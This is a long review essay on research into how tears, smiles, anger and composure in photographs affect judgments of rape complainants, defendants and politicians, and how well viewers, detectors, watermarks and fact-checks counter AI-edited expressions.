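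Jurors rely on witnesses' demeanour. Chalmers and colleagues showed 863 members of the Scottish public an hour-long film of either a rape trial or an assault trial over a stabbing, and recorded the deliberations of 64 juries. In 54 juries, jurors discussed how witnesses gave their evidence. Jurors in 24 of the 32 rape juries talked about how emotional a witness was, compared with three of the 32 assault juries. The rape complainant was a woman and the assault complainant was a man, so either the crime or the complainant's gender could explain the difference.

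Some courts encourage this. Scottish judges' standard directions tell jurors that they may consider witnesses' body language when deciding whom to believe.

Ellison reports in *Complainant Credibility & General Expert Witness Testimony in Rape Trials* that mock jurors were less likely to treat a calm demeanour as necessarily a problem for the complainant if they had received guidance on how rape victims may behave. It made little difference whether the guidance came from an expert early in the trial or from the judge at the end. But the guidance did not noticeably change jurors' expectation that a victim would fight back or have injuries. Expectations about composure may be easier to correct than some others, at least when the correction comes before the verdict and from someone with authority.

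### Remorse, composure and smiles in the dock

Defendants face a harder problem than complainants, because distress can make them look either innocent or sorry for what they did. *The ‘emotional defendant effect’* (van Doorn and Kunst, 2025) reviews 32 experiments on how a defendant's emotions affect judgments of guilt and sentences. The evidence is weak, because the participants in 23 of the experiments were university students and only about six experiments clearly had at least 50 people in every group.

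People tend to think defendants guiltier when they show less emotion. In four of six experiments that compared more and less emotional defendants, participants thought the unemotional one guiltier, though in one this was true only of women and in another only when participants had reason to expect an emotional suspect. A fifth experiment, about a student accused of cheating in an exam, gave the opposite result. When the evidence favoured the student, participants thought an anxious one guiltier than a calm one.

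In five experiments by DeCelles and colleagues, people who angrily denied a theft, a robbery or an affair seemed guiltier than people who denied it calmly. The 136 legal professionals tested in one of the experiments made the same judgment. Anger is a natural reaction to a false accusation, so judging people this way could easily hurt innocent people.

Remorse can make a defendant look guiltier, because it suggests that there is something to be sorry for. In one experiment, 188 students watched a defendant in a murder or manslaughter case who either looked remorseful or did not. The remorseful version received more guilty verdicts when he gave no explanation of what had happened, but fewer when he denied the offence. Remorse seems to help defendants more at sentencing, but not reliably. Of 11 experiments, five found an effect, mostly towards lighter sentences, and six found none. None of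 the five sentencing experiments on rape or sexual assault found that the defendant's emotions affected the sentence.

The defence lawyer Jeffrey Lichtman guessed that some people would take Levy Armstrong's tears in the White House picture for guilt. Her case resembles that of the defendant who looked remorseful and gave no explanation, because a still picture includes no denial and the caption supplied the accusation. However, visible distress more often made defendants seem less guilty, and viewers may have thought she was crying out of fear. Lichtman could be right about some viewers, but the experiments don't support a confident prediction about viewers on average.

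Smiling seems to be the worst expression for a defendant, though there is little evidence. In a 1976 experiment, 90 students recommended a sentence for a petty thief. They were harshest when the thief looked joyful and most lenient when the thief looked distressed, with neutral and angry expressions in between. In a Norwegian experiment from 2012, 175 students watched a man accused of rape who appeared despairing, neutral or light-hearted (sometimes laughing). His expression did not directly affect their verdicts. But the more cheerful he was, the less credible he seemed, and participants who found him less credible were more likely to think him guilty.

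Expressions have influenced real juries too. Ronald Cotton, an American, went to prison for a rape he had not committed. Chalmers and colleagues note that jurors later said his facial expressions had influenced their decision to convict him.

### Edits that make someone look calm

An editor can therefore harm someone by making her look calmer. Suppose a woman weeps while telling reporters about an assault, and a friend of the man she accuses posts a photograph of her with the tears removed and her forehead smoothed. People who see it will judge her as they judge composed complainants. The experiments measure only the difference in credibility between the distressed and composed versions, so if visible distress raises a complainant's credibility by 0.3, removing it lowers her credibility by the same amount.

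Such an edit may harm her at least as much as adding tears harms someone else. Tears added to an average face lower perceived competence by about 0.1 or less, whereas the emotional victim effect is probably at least 0.2. The comparison is rough, because being thought incompetent and being thought a liar are different harms. Most of the experiments on complainants also changed more than the face, and a single photograph may have a smaller effect than a whole testimony. But if a woman's case depends on being believed, even a small loss of credibility could matter more to her than a larger loss of perceived competence would to most people.

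A jury would normally see the complainant herself, so an edited photograph would do most of its damage outside the courtroom. It could reach neighbours, employers, and witnesses or other victims deciding whether to come forward. These people may have read only a headline, without the details that would help them judge her account.

If someone uses an AI editor to change the expression of a woman photographed outside a courthouse, adding a smile would probably harm her credibility more than making her face blank, judging by experiments in which cheerful children lost credibility more consistently than calm ones. Asking for a smile would also seem much friendlier, and the editor can't tell from that instruction alone whether the user is a relative who wants a nicer photograph or someone who wants her to look like a liar.

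Adding distress can also mislead people. A false accuser who looks composed in a real photograph might seem more believable with tears added. This could harm the person she accuses, who may not appear in the picture.

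## What do tears, smiles and anger do to politicians?

Politicians are natural targets for hostile edits, but voters judge them differently from the strangers in most experiments on tears. Voters usually know a politician's party, and many formed their opinion of that party long ago. Tears and anger can still reduce a politician's support, and smiles may win a few votes, mainly for female candidates. These effects look small compared with party loyalty, but voters can't rely on that loyalty in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party.

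### Muskie and Clinton

In February 1972 Edmund Muskie, the front-runner for the Democratic presidential nomination, denounced the conservative editor of the Manchester Union Leader, a New Hampshire newspaper, outside its offices. The paper had claimed that Muskie used a slur for French Canadians and that his wife was a foul-mouthed chain-smoker. He choked up and wiped his face. Journalists described him as sobbing, though he later said he had only been wiping away melting snow. According to *When Water Works* (Neville-Shepard, 2012), many Americans began to doubt that Muskie was stable enough to be president, and he soon lost his lead. Muskie thought he had been "weak" when people wanted someone strong and steady.

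In January 2008 Hillary Clinton teared up in a New Hampshire café when someone asked about the difficulties of campaigning. Pundits accused her of "doing the Muskie", and even her closest advisers thought the tears would cost her the nomination. The next day she won the state's primary, although polls had put Barack Obama ahead. Many commentators then credited the tears with making her seem human.

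The stories of Muskie and Clinton don't establish that tears ruined him or rescued her. Muskie won the New Hampshire primary, by 46% to 37%, and suffered mainly because people had expected him to win by more. The 2008 polls may simply have been wrong, and Clinton lost the nomination in the end. We can't know how either campaign would have gone without the tears. The two stories are also famous because of what happened next, so we don't hear about candidates who tear up and then do about as well as expected.

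Neville-Shepard partly avoids this last problem by listing the tearful moments of the whole 2008 campaign. There were at least ten: five by Joe Biden, two each by Clinton and Mitt Romney, and one by Obama. Only three drew much criticism, all Clinton's or Romney's. Obama wept when he announced his grandmother's death, and Biden choked up twice while recalling people's kindness after his wife and daughter died. This pattern fits the experiments on strangers, in which tears did less harm when viewers could see a good reason for them.

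Neville-Shepard argues that reactions to a candidate's tears depend on the candidate's gender, how much of an outsider the candidate seems, whether the tears look sincere, how heavy and frequent they are, and whether the situation explains them. Five factors can explain almost any pattern in ten episodes, so they are better treated as hypotheses. One of them has some independent support. Neville-Shepard suggests that tears help candidates who normally seem steely, such as Ronald Reagan, and Wróbel and colleagues found that tears made cold-looking strangers seem slightly more honest and warm-looking strangers slightly less honest.

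### Are women punished more?

Patricia Schroeder, a congresswoman who cried in 1987 after announcing that she would not run for president, said that crying had become a badge of courage for men but was "still a scarlet letter" for women. Deborah Jordan Brooks, a political scientist at Dartmouth, tested this belief by having participants read newspaper articles about male or female candidates who cried, got angry, acted tough or made an embarrassing factual mistake. In *He Runs, She Runs*, Brooks concludes that crying and anger hurt both men and women, and that voters did not penalise women more than men for any of the four behaviours.

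Brooks told Kalb (2013), in *Q&A with Professor Deborah Jordan Brooks*, that she thinks people still believe in a double standard because they see women at a disadvantage at work and in their social lives and assume that politics is the same. She may be right that politics is different. Brescoll and Uhlmann found that people offered angry women less pay than angry men, but voters may see a woman who runs for office as a politician first.

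There is also little evidence that voters generally penalise female candidates. Schwarz and Coppock (2022) reanalysed 67 experiments from around the world in which people chose between hypothetical candidates. Being a woman raised a candidate's support by about two percentage points on average. The candidates were not described as crying or shouting, so the experiments can't show whether an emotional woman would keep this advantage.

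People may sometimes judge men more harshly than women for the emotions they show. Karl and Cormack's *Big Boys Don't Cry* (2023) varied the politician's gender, emotion and policy area in a survey experiment with a diverse national sample. Respondents punished men for not being "manly" enough on issues that stereotypes assign to men, which typically include defence and crime. Women had more freedom to show emotion across all issues, and did as well as men, or better, when they showed emotions that people think of as masculine. The results also varied with the situation and the politician's party.

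These results are compatible with Brooks's if the penalty for men appears only on certain issues and shrinks when researchers average over many. They also resemble the findings on crying at work, where men seem to be penalised most in settings that demand composure. A hostile editor could exploit this by choosing the caption. Tears would probably hurt a defence minister more if he were captioned as discussing a troop deployment than as visiting a hospital.

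The main weakness of Brooks's experiments as evidence about edited pictures is that participants only read that a candidate had cried. They had to imagine the crying, and may have pictured something more dignified than the White House's edit.

### Angela Merkel's anger

*Gender, Candidate Emotional Expression, and Voter Reactions During Televised Debates* (Boussalis, Coan and colleagues, 2021) examines politicians' real expressions in the four German election debates between Angela Merkel and her Social Democratic opponents in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. Software scored how happy or angry the speakers looked in every frame. Other researchers had recorded live reactions from 46 to 154 voters per debate, who turned a dial from 1 to 7 to show which candidate was making the better impression. Boussalis and colleagues then calculated how these ratings changed in the seconds after a speaker's expression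 changed.

In two of the four debates, looking angrier hurt Merkel's ratings compared with her opponents'. Looking happier helped her in three. Her opponents tended to gain from looking angrier and to gain nothing or lose a little from looking happier. A rise of one standard deviation in an expression changed viewers' dial ratings by 0.05 to 0.2 points. A typical viewer's own ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, so the largest of these effects corresponds to a *d* of at most about 0.2. Boussalis and colleagues consider effects of this size notable because the viewers were unusually interested in politics, had fairly settled opinions, and moved the dial only two or three times a minute.

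A politician's face changes along with the words, so it is hard to tell which of the two viewers are reacting to. Merkel looked happy when she talked about rising employment, and viewers may have liked the news more than the smile. One of her opponents, Peer Steinbrück, looked angry about American policy on Syria. The team adjusted for the general type of topic and for how positive the words were, but these adjustments are crude. Merkel also showed very little anger, so the estimates of its effect depend on brief, faint displays.

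Because the same woman appeared in all four debates, the team also couldn't separate the effect of her gender from that of her style. As a check, they analysed a 2017 debate between smaller parties that included two women, one from the far left and one from the far right. Looking angry lowered the women's ratings again, but looking happy didn't raise them. Fewer than 40 viewers took part, so this adds only a little evidence.

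Brooks isolated the effect of gender using written descriptions, whereas the study of German debates used real faces but couldn't isolate that effect. Together, the results are consistent with a small extra penalty for angry women in politics but make a large one unlikely. Neither study provides much evidence about tears on camera. Boussalis and colleagues note that candidates rarely show sadness or fear in public because these emotions signal submission. Voters and researchers therefore have almost no real footage of such expressions.

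### Smiles and votes

Japanese election officials deliver every candidate's printed manifesto to each household, and most manifestos include a portrait. In *The Strategic Smile*, Asano, Ono and Endo (2025) used software to score smiles from 0 to 1 in 9,467 of these portraits from nine lower-house elections between 1996 and 2021. Women scored 0.25 higher than comparable men. A full smile went with 1.3 more percentage points of the vote than no smile for men, and about 3.5 more for women. Unsmiling women received about 3.6 points less than comparable unsmiling men, but the gap was less than half as large between women and men with full smiles.

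The team then scored 1,074 posters from the 2024 election with different software. Women again smiled more than men, and smiling was again associated with more votes for women but not for men.

Asano and colleagues conclude that voters punish women who don't smile. They may be right, but the candidates chose their own portraits. A candidate who expects to win may smile more easily, and a well-funded party can hire a better photographer. They adjusted for age, time in office and membership of the ruling party, among other things, but not for which opposition party a candidate belonged to. A small party whose candidates all pose sternly and always lose would produce some of the same pattern.

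In *Can a beautiful smile win the vote?*, Masch, Gassner and Rosar studied the campaign portraits of all 1,779 district candidates from the six main parties in Germany's 2017 federal election, adjusting for party. Smiling was associated with a gain of less than one percentage point in vote share, and the difference between men and women was not statistically significant. *Leading or Cheer-Leading?* (2020) reports that in South Korea's 2014 local elections, smiling on posters helped women in races with several candidates and made little difference for men.

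| Election | Source | What a smile went with |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1996–2021 | Asano and colleagues | About 3.5 points more of the vote for women, 1.3 for men |
| Japan, 2024 | Asano and colleagues | More votes for women, no gain for men |
| Germany, 2017 | Masch and colleagues | Less than 1 point, with no clear difference between women and men |
| South Korea, 2014 | *Leading or Cheer-Leading?* | More votes for women in races with several candidates, little effect for men |

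In *Self-presentation and Conditional Voter Bias Against Women*, Lippmann (2026) examined manifesto photographs from the French parliamentary elections of 2017, 2022 and 2024. Women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to smile in them, and only women who didn't smile received fewer votes than comparable men. He then used AI to generate images of politicians with different expressions and asked people online to evaluate candidates who were identical except for their expression.

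A smile made people more willing to vote for a candidate and made the candidate seem warmer and more attractive, and all three gains were larger for women. It did not change how competent the candidate seemed, although Reis and colleagues found in 1990 that smiling people seemed more competent. It made both men and women look less authoritative. Lippmann concludes that women who smile avoid losing votes but undermine their own authority.

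His experiment is the closest of these to an expression edit. It suggests that erasing a woman politician's smile would probably lose her some votes, and that adding one to a picture of her announcing a military operation might make her look less fit to command it. However, the candidates in the experiment had no party record or reputation, and people only said how they would vote. I expect the same edit to have a smaller effect on a well-known politician.

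### Newsrooms already choose the face

Long before AI editors existed, newspapers influenced how politicians looked by choosing among real photographs. Researchers can now study these choices by editing expressions. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) trained a model to guess which news outlet had published a photograph, comparing similar pictures from the same or similar events in which the main difference was the politician's expression. When AI was used to add a smile to photographs of Donald Trump, the model's guesses shifted systematically. Outlets therefore seem to differ in how often they show him smiling, even when they cover the same event. This result doesn't show whether the choice of photographs changed readers' opinions of Trump.

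Political campaigns choose pictures too. *Faces Speak Louder Than Words* (2024) compares the facial expressions in Democratic and Republican posts about Trump during the 2024 presidential campaign. After his criminal conviction in May, and especially after a gunman tried to kill him in July, Democrats but not Republicans posted pictures in which he looked afraid. Images of him looking angry or disgusted became more common on both sides. Republicans seem to have wanted anger that suggested strength, while Democrats looked for signs of weakness, as the White House did with Levy Armstrong.

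Search engines also select pictures, though the result may be unintended. In *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), an audit of image searches before the 2023 Swiss federal elections, about 65% of the images of women candidates showed them smiling, compared with 61% for men. Positive expressions were nearly four times as common as negative ones. People who look up a candidate will therefore mostly see pleasant expressions, which may slightly offset the effect of a single hostile picture.

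Todorov and Porter found that the choice of which real photograph to show can bias strangers' impressions of a person. In another study, reactions to a picture of John Kerry in a NASA suit suggest that partisans enjoy an unflattering picture mostly when it shows an opponent. Neither study measured votes.

A newspaper can find a politician squinting or scowling in almost any set of photographs, but it will rarely find one sobbing, because politicians take care not to sob in public. AI can now create images of the expressions that are hardest to find in real photographs. Their rarity may also make these images less believable, since a viewer who has never seen a politician cry has some reason to be suspicious.

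### Making a leader look old or ill

An editor who wants a leader to seem unfit for office can make them look exhausted, deepen their wrinkles and thin their hair. Wrinkles and hair are lasting features, so changing them is not strictly an expression edit.

Some Japanese candidates edit their own portraits to look younger, darkening grey hair and smoothing wrinkles, according to Asano and colleagues, evidently because they believe that looking old loses votes. The German data allow a rough estimate of how many. Masch and colleagues had 24 students rate each candidate's attractiveness on a seven-point scale, and each extra point was associated with about one more percentage point of the vote. If an edit made a candidate look so worn out that ratings fell by two points, and if attractiveness causes the extra votes, the candidate would lose about two percentage points. Both conditions are uncertain,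 and it would be unusual for every voter in a district to see the edited picture and not the real one.

This estimate also covers only appearance. Voters have good reason to care whether a president is seriously ill, but little reason to care whether a protester cried during her arrest. People who think less of a weeping lawyer's ability are reading too much into a face, whereas people who see a convincing fake picture of a slumped, vacant president and worry about who is running the country are reasoning sensibly from false evidence. Such pictures could therefore do more harm than pictures of similarly intense tears.

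Misleading pictures of a leader's health don't require AI. In June 2024, opponents of Joe Biden shared a cropped clip from a G7 summit in Italy that seemed to show him wandering away from the other leaders. The wider shot showed that he had turned towards a parachutist who had just landed. The clip was persuasive because many voters already thought Biden was too old for the job. An AI edit could exploit the same belief, but there would be no wider shot to correct it, only other pictures of the same moment.

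It is hard to say which leaders a frail-looking edit would hurt most. The largest effect would probably be on voters with no firm view, because one more picture may add little for those who already think a leader is failing, and those who think he is vigorous may not believe it. Nobody seems to have tested this by showing voters such an edit of a leader they know.

### What party loyalty absorbs

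In the German study, party mattered much more than smiling. Among candidates with the same smile, attractiveness and other characteristics, Social Democrats received about 11 points less than Christian Democrats, and candidates from some smaller parties received about 27 or 28 points less. A smile added less than one point. Masch and colleagues counted only the votes that Germans cast for a named local candidate, where appearance should matter most, and not their separate votes for a party.

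An effect of less than one percentage point can still decide a close race. Voters cast about 150,000 votes in the average German district in 2017, so 0.86 points, the larger of the team's two estimates, is about 1,300 votes. But a hostile edit would have to reach most of the district's voters to have that effect, and the candidate's supporters could respond by spreading the real photograph.

Party loyalty also has limits, which may be tighter for women politicians. Durham University's *Study finds women politicians are judged more harshly than men* (2025) describes an experiment led by Tessa Ditonto. Participants learned about a Democrat and a Republican in an invented congressional race, then voted for one. The researchers varied the candidates' gender and added fake scandals. Voters judged women who departed from their party's views or expectations more harshly than men who did the same.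 Ditonto's team did not test whether looking weak or frightened counts as such a departure, though it might in a party that values toughness.

Party loyalty doesn't protect a politician in a primary, because voters must choose between members of the same party. Muskie and Clinton were both competing in primaries when they shed their famous tears. Voters in primaries and non-partisan local elections have less information to guide their choice, so a picture edited to hurt a candidate can change it more easily. In a general election, the same picture would mostly reach people who had already decided how to vote, and it would be more likely to amuse the politician's opponents than to win over her supporters.

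## Can viewers spot an edited expression, and does a label undo its effect?

The experiments on tears and smiles mostly measure how viewers respond when they believe a doctored photograph is real. Outside the laboratory, viewers may notice the edit or a platform may label it, but neither protects the person in the picture much. People detect small edits to real photographs only slightly more often than they would by guessing. Labels and fact-checks help more, but in most experiments they undid only part of the damage.

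### How often people notice

In 2017, Sophie Nightingale of the University of Warwick and her colleagues asked more than 1,300 people whether photographs of real scenes had been altered. The team had edited some of them, in ways as slight as whitening a person's teeth. People judged 60% of the photographs correctly in one experiment and 65% in the other, according to Axios' *We aren't very good at spotting fake photos* (2017), while guessing would have given 50%.

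People do about as well with AI edits. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, 153 participants caught 63.8% of the edited photographs but also called 28.4% of the untouched ones edited. They seem to have relied partly on faint changes outside the edited area, because they caught only 57.4% of the edits where those changes were smallest.

*SAGI* (2025) had people draw a box around the part of a photograph that AI had filled in. They judged 74% of the easier pictures correctly, but only 35% of the pictures that the team's software had rated as deceptive, which is worse than guessing. Even on the easier pictures, the overlap between their box and the real edit averaged only 40% of the area the two covered together.

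Neither of those tests focused on faces. For *From Deception to Perception* (2025), researchers edited 300 portraits to use in research on bias and had about eight people check each one. All of the portraits passed. So few judges per portrait can't rule out that some viewers in a large audience would notice the edits, but most apparently would not.

Wholly generated images are sometimes easier to spot than edited ones, depending on which images researchers pick. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised 76% of generated images and 74% of real photographs. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately used difficult pictures, and his 165 participants got 54% right and barely improved with practice. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues,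 reports a 62% success rate across about 287,000 judgments in an online quiz run by Microsoft. The quiz included both wholly generated and partly AI-filled images, and TechSpot lists the partly filled ones among the most convincing fakes. Image tools have improved since most of these tests, so people today probably do worse.

Looking for longer helps a little. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes?* reports that people recognised 72% of generated images after one second and 80% after ten, which is longer than someone scrolling through a news feed usually looks at a stranger's face. Simple portraits were harder to recognise as generated than group photographs.

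*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) argues that to spot an edit, a viewer has to look at the changed part and then, separately, recognise that something is wrong with it. If so, hostile edits to faces are especially hard to catch. Viewers will notice a sobbing woman in the middle of a photograph, but sobbing seems normal for someone in handcuffs, so looking straight at the edit doesn't expose it.

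Knowing the person probably helps viewers spot an edited expression. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), people used AI to edit their own photographs and rated the edits to faces worst, partly because the results were unpredictable. However, one participant found a cloudy scene "more real" after the AI added sunlight. Friends of someone shown in a hostile edit may see that the face is wrong, but most people who see the edit are strangers.

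Software does better than people. Microsoft's detector, which was still in development, reportedly scored 95%. *Detecting Localized Deepfake Manipulations Using Action Unit-Guided Video Representations* (2025) describes a detector for small facial edits in video, including added smiles, sadness and anger. It tracks the movements of individual facial muscles and outperformed earlier methods. But its confidence dropped when the person faced sideways or something covered part of the face, as often happens in pictures of arrests.

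Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when few pictures are edited. If one photograph in a hundred is edited, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of edited photographs and 95% of unedited ones would be wrong about five of every six it flagged. People who judge as the 153 participants did would be wrong about 44 of every 45 they flagged.

### A watermark check that changed its answer

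Provenance marks avoid this problem in principle, because software can check for a mark left by the editing tool instead of analyzing the picture for signs of editing. Google's SynthID, for example, detects hidden markers that the company's AI tools put in images.

The Intercept's first SynthID test of the White House picture of Levy Armstrong indicated that someone had altered it with Google's AI tools, and the site published that finding. It then ran more tests at Google's request and got inconsistent results, including one that classified the picture as authentic. A Google spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy, but did not answer repeated questions about it. The Intercept revised the article and its headline two days after publication.

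The "authentic" result was wrong whichever tool the White House used, because the picture had certainly been altered. A check for Google's marker can show only that the marker is present. If the check doesn't find it, the picture may be an unedited photograph or may have come from another company's editor, and a tool that calls both authentic misleads the people who check. The first result may well have been right. We can't tell from one picture how often such checks fail, but a journalist who ran only the later test could have vouched for an altered picture.

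Even a mark that worked perfectly would show only that a tool had changed something, so the same mark could appear on a picture with a brightened sky and on one with added tears. Other marks, such as C2PA content credentials, have been adopted unevenly, and few people know about them, according to gen-ai.news' *AI-Edited Photos Can Lead People to Form False Memories* (2026).

The White House picture was easy to expose because Noem had already posted the original. If the only published photograph of a moment is the edited one, viewers have nothing to compare it with.

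### Smiles and angry faces that viewers believe are fake

Whether labelling a detected fake helps may depend on the expression. Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, told 30 people that some of the faces they would see were deepfakes, realistic fakes made by AI. In fact, every picture was a photograph of a real person. The word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared before each face. The faces were smiling, angry or neutral, and each stayed on screen for less than a second. Participants rated the expression from 1 (very negative) to 101 (very positive). Across the group, each face appeared equally often with each word, so only the word could explain a difference in ratings between the two labels.

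Smiles averaged 75.0 when participants thought they were real and 73.1 when they thought they were fake, and participants took slightly longer to rate the supposedly fake ones. The difference for angry faces was half a point and could easily be chance. The effect on smiles is real but tiny, because a smiling face scored 26.9 points above a neutral one with the word "REAL" and 25.7 with the word "FAKE". The "FAKE" label therefore removed less than 5% of what a smile adds.

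The team also recorded participants' brain activity through the scalp. Early responses to smiles that participants believed were real differed from responses to neutral faces, while responses to smiles they believed were fake did not. But the team acknowledges that the direct test of whether the label changed the response to smiles was not significant, so the ratings are the firmer evidence.

Eiserbeck and colleagues suggest that people stay alert to signs of threat whatever the source, but readily discount positive information. They warn that flagging an image as fake may not protect against its negative effects, which would be bad for someone whose face has been edited to look furious. However, participants rated only the expression, not the person, and a face can look angry even when viewers know it isn't real. "Fake" also meant that the person did not exist, whereas an edited expression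 appears on a real person, whose reputation it could damage.

In October 2026, a second small experiment separated the effect of a face's origin from the effect of its label. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people AI-generated and real faces labelled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not labelled. Some of the labels were false. Brain responses to generated and real faces did not clearly differ. Labelled faces seemed to draw a slightly stronger early response, and falsely labelled ones a slightly stronger response a moment later, as if people noticed the label and then reconsidered the face. But the plausible range for both effects includes zero, so neither is established.

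Eye tracking showed that a label made people's eyes stop on a generated face about 4% more often, but each stop was about 5% shorter, so total viewing time stayed about the same. On real faces, the number of stops barely changed. Labels also made no difference to a late brain response that researchers associate with emotion.

Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that the label is viewers' only cue to whether a realistic face is real or generated. Their own preparation counts against this, because they first had 169 people rate 320 generated faces and set out to use those that looked reliably artificial. More importantly for expression edits, they did not compare expressions or ask what participants thought of the people shown. The study is therefore evidence that labels change how people look at a face, but not that labels change their opinion of the person.

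### Warnings and fact-checks

Research on fake videos does measure viewers' opinions. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a fake video, apparently filmed in secret, of an invented local official admitting to taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

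In the second experiment, people who saw the fake without a warning gave an average of 2.14. Those who had read beforehand that the video was a deepfake gave 0.62, and those who saw a version with noise drowning out the confession gave −0.29. The warning removed a little under two-thirds of the video's effect. Many people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it. In the first experiment, for example, a participant who accepted this might reason that the man "admitted" it, as if the confession had happened. The third experiment, with a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, gave similar results.

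Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run and then watched a deepfaked witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning made them less convinced of the politician's guilt, but their belief stayed higher than that of people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Even when they got both this information and the warning, about half of the video's effect remained.

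Viewers sometimes doubt a fake without a warning, but their doubts don't fully protect the person shown. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians a post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In the deepfake version, she said that Christian refugees from Ukraine were particularly welcome. Participants found the deepfake much less credible than the authentic video (2.37 against 3.78 out of 7), yet rated her integrity lower after seeing it (3.54 against 4.06, *d* = 0.30). Versions with cruder editing or only a misleading caption were more credible and harmed her ratings less, though these smaller differences could be due to chance.

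*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and followed them for a week. Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and Dutch participants saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, giving an anti-immigrant speech. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people in both countries doubted the videos but still thought less of the politicians, especially if they had supported them before. A fact-check straight after the video made people doubt it more but didn't repair the politician's reputation. General advice on spotting false news had almost no effect. Most of the damage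 had faded on its own by the end of the week.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a much more hopeful result with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice substantially harmed an innocent politician, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it.

| Study | Target of the fake | Correction | What was left of the damage |
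|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | Invented official | Warning before the video | Over a third |
| Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | Invented politician accused by a witness | Warning, plus facts discrediting the witness | About half |
| Hameleers and colleagues | Pelosi and Buma | Fact-check after the video | The loss of reputation, most of which faded within a week |
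| Dan | Invented politician | Journalistic fact-check | Little or none |

The results in the last two rows may differ because viewers believed the fakes to different degrees. A fact-check can only remove damage that depends on people believing the fake. Viewers of the Pelosi and Buma videos already suspected that something was wrong, so they learned little from the fact-check, and the videos must have lowered their opinions in some other way. Perhaps they found it unpleasant to watch a politician they liked say such things. Dan's politician was fictitious, so participants had no record to compare with the video and more reason to believe it, and the fact-check could correct that false belief. This explanation fits both results, but a proper test would show known and invented politicians in the same experiment.

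People who accepted Clark and Lewandowsky's warning that a video was fake still thought the official who confessed in it was guilty. But both the man and the video were invented, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story, as a film audience would. If so, the experiments exaggerate how long a fake's influence lasts after a warning.

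Spearing and colleagues offer another reason, which applies best to their own experiments. Their story included a woman with fractured ribs, so somebody must have been driving the car. Without the witness's accusation, the crash has no culprit, and people may hold on to a discredited answer because they have no other. Correcting a fake bribery scandal leaves no such gap, because if the politician never took the money, there is nothing left to explain. The researchers also point out that corrections often eliminate the effect of false stories on general impressions of a person.

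Warnings also have drawbacks. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake warning on a real video of the confession, the man's average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. A guilty person could exploit this by calling genuine footage fake. A general reminder that deepfakes exist also lowered belief in the real video, though it didn't make people more likely to think it was fake. In the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about the video also made people trust its voiceover less.

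*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* warns that if every AI-edited picture is labeled, even those with trivial edits, people could stop noticing the labels. The warnings in these experiments were hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on screen for at least five seconds, and they expect the subtler labels on real platforms to work less well.

### False memories

A fake can also change what people think they remember. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), 443 people learned of invented scandals about politicians from home-made deepfakes, synthetic audio or text. The politicians included Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, two of the best known in Ireland, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. After each story, participants said whether they remembered the event. The deepfakes produced false memories, and in some cases lowered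 the share of people who said they would vote for the politician by up to 20%. But they were not consistently more effective than text, which suggests that much of the effect came from the story.

In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers confirmed that no measurable change in beliefs or memories lasted after a debriefing. A debriefing corrects people more fully than a label does, because the researchers themselves tell them that the story was invented.

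The evidence on edited photographs is older and less specific to AI. Weikmann and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Nash, *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs*, as showing that even a poorly doctored picture can lead people to misremember an event. They say such results occur because memories draw on many sources, including photographs, and people lose track of which source a detail came from. The gen-ai.news article describes newer work in which people who saw AI-edited photographs or videos formed false memories and were more confident in them. The article gives no sample size or effect size, so it adds little evidence.

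If people do lose track of sources, someone who read a correction of the White House picture could still remember, months later, that Levy Armstrong cried. Weikmann and colleagues mention a related possibility, the sleeper effect, in which people forget that a message was unreliable but remember its content. The damage to Pelosi and Buma instead faded within days. But a week is a short time to test forgetting, and a person's reputation can recover while people still remember a false detail.

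### From faked words to changed expressions

Few of these studies changed only an expression. Eiserbeck and colleagues changed nothing in the pictures, and the experiments on warnings and fact-checks showed people who appeared to say things. *A deepfake-based study on facial expressiveness and social outcomes* (Renier, Shubham and colleagues, 2024) used deepfakes to vary smiling, nodding and gaze, but as a tool for studying those behaviours, much as psychologists use images with the tears erased. This method seems sound, because *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* (Becker, Conduit and colleagues, 2024) found that people perceived emotions in deepfakes much as they did in real videos. It is therefore reasonable to apply research on real expressions to edited ones, but the finding doesn't show how viewers react once they learn of the edit.

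The detection results probably carry over best, since added tears should be no easier to spot than whitened teeth unless the editor overdoes them.

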